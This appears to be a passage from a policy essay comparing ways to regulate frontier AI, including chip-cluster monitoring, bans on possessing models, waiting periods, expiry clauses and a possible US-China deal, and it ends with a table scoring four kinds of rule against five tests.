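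A government could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would already require countries to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. It would also restrict some AI research, because better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. The research restriction is the most serious conflict with dynamism because it directly limits criticism and learning, while inspectors can count chips without deciding what anyone may read or publish.

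The Act's ban on possession is another problem because people have already downloaded open models to their own computers, and some of those models may have a forbidden trait. Police would have to either search private machines to enforce the ban fully, or ignore most violations and choose a few people to prosecute.

Waiting periods need much less surveillance of the public because they apply only to a few companies. But someone inside each company has to check whether its researchers are using the new model to improve capabilities or to study safety, so Amodei's speed limit depends on his embedded evaluators. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, without intruding on anyone's privacy at home.

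### Sacks and regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Others were already suspicious in June, when Anthropic called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Outside testing and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, but a waiting period hurts the leading company most, because rivals can catch up while its best model goes unused. Amodei also does not ask for the protection from state laws and lawsuits that one would expect from a company seeking shelter. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that states should be free to go further in most areas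 and that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability.

OpenAI's proposal deserves more suspicion on this point. If the leading companies agreed among themselves to limit how good their products become, they would avoid some of the cost of competing. That could be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, but it is very close to the collusion against new ideas that Postrel warns about. A legislature should set any such limit in public, so that newcomers and critics have a say.

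### Expiry, exit conditions and governments

If a ban had an expiry date, its supporters would have to present evidence to renew it, as Dickinson and Frazier want for AI statutes generally. A deadlocked legislature could let the ban lapse, and that risk matters most where one mistake would be unrecoverable. A short extension while courts or legislators examined new evidence would reduce the risk.

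A stated condition for lifting a ban is better still if someone can meet it by making AI safer. But under the Act, a company could solve every safety problem and still have to wait for the department to fill its vacancies, and a hostile Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to pay for staff. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. That gives the pause a purpose, but its end would depend on diplomats' judgement of China's intentions.

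A ban on developing dangerous AI systems that applied equally to governments would avoid the weakness of a ban on private nuclear weapons, which leaves the state free to keep its own. The law would have to cover governments explicitly, because American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. A law with the wording "no person may develop" such a system might leave the Pentagon free to build one.

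Governments would also need some assurance about one another. Amodei has proposed a deal in which the United States and China would ban dangerous uses, test models before release, limit the speed of self-improvement, and be able to pause development together. But he also wants to use export controls and other measures to slow China down. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that these aims conflict, because China has less reason to make a deal if it expects the restrictions to continue even after a deal.

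### The four kinds on the five tests

| Test | Use | Trait | Level of ability | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Developers choose how to prevent the use. | Can stop research on defences against the trait. | Free below the limit, though the yardstick may favour some methods. | Delays one application of a new model. |
| Generic units | Describes conduct that any technology might assist. | Clear for weapons, vague for deception. | Perplexity suits language models and may not suit their successors. | Someone must define "significantly greater capabilities." |
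| Commitments | The wording can last for decades. | A lawful model may become unlawful when testers discover a trait. | The limit moves, perhaps often. | Companies can plan around a fixed wait, but not one that officials can extend at will. |
| Criticism and competition | Leaves both open. | Nobody may offer a safer version that keeps the trait. | Nobody may build a better model to prove the limit wrong. | Rivals can catch up while the leader waits. |
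| Nested frameworks | Companies can add stricter rules. | One definition binds everyone. | Companies can add lower limits, but cannot leave. | Companies can choose to wait longer. |

A ban on a dangerous use passes all five tests if legislators describe the use precisely. A fixed waiting period does nearly as well, though its benefits depend on how evaluators use the time. A ban on a trait is acceptable if independent testers can measure the trait and developers can remove it. That may soon be true of help with biological weapons, but it is not true of deception. A limit on general ability fails the competition test outright, as would a soft pause while it lasted. Only a serious prospect of unrecoverable harm could justify either.
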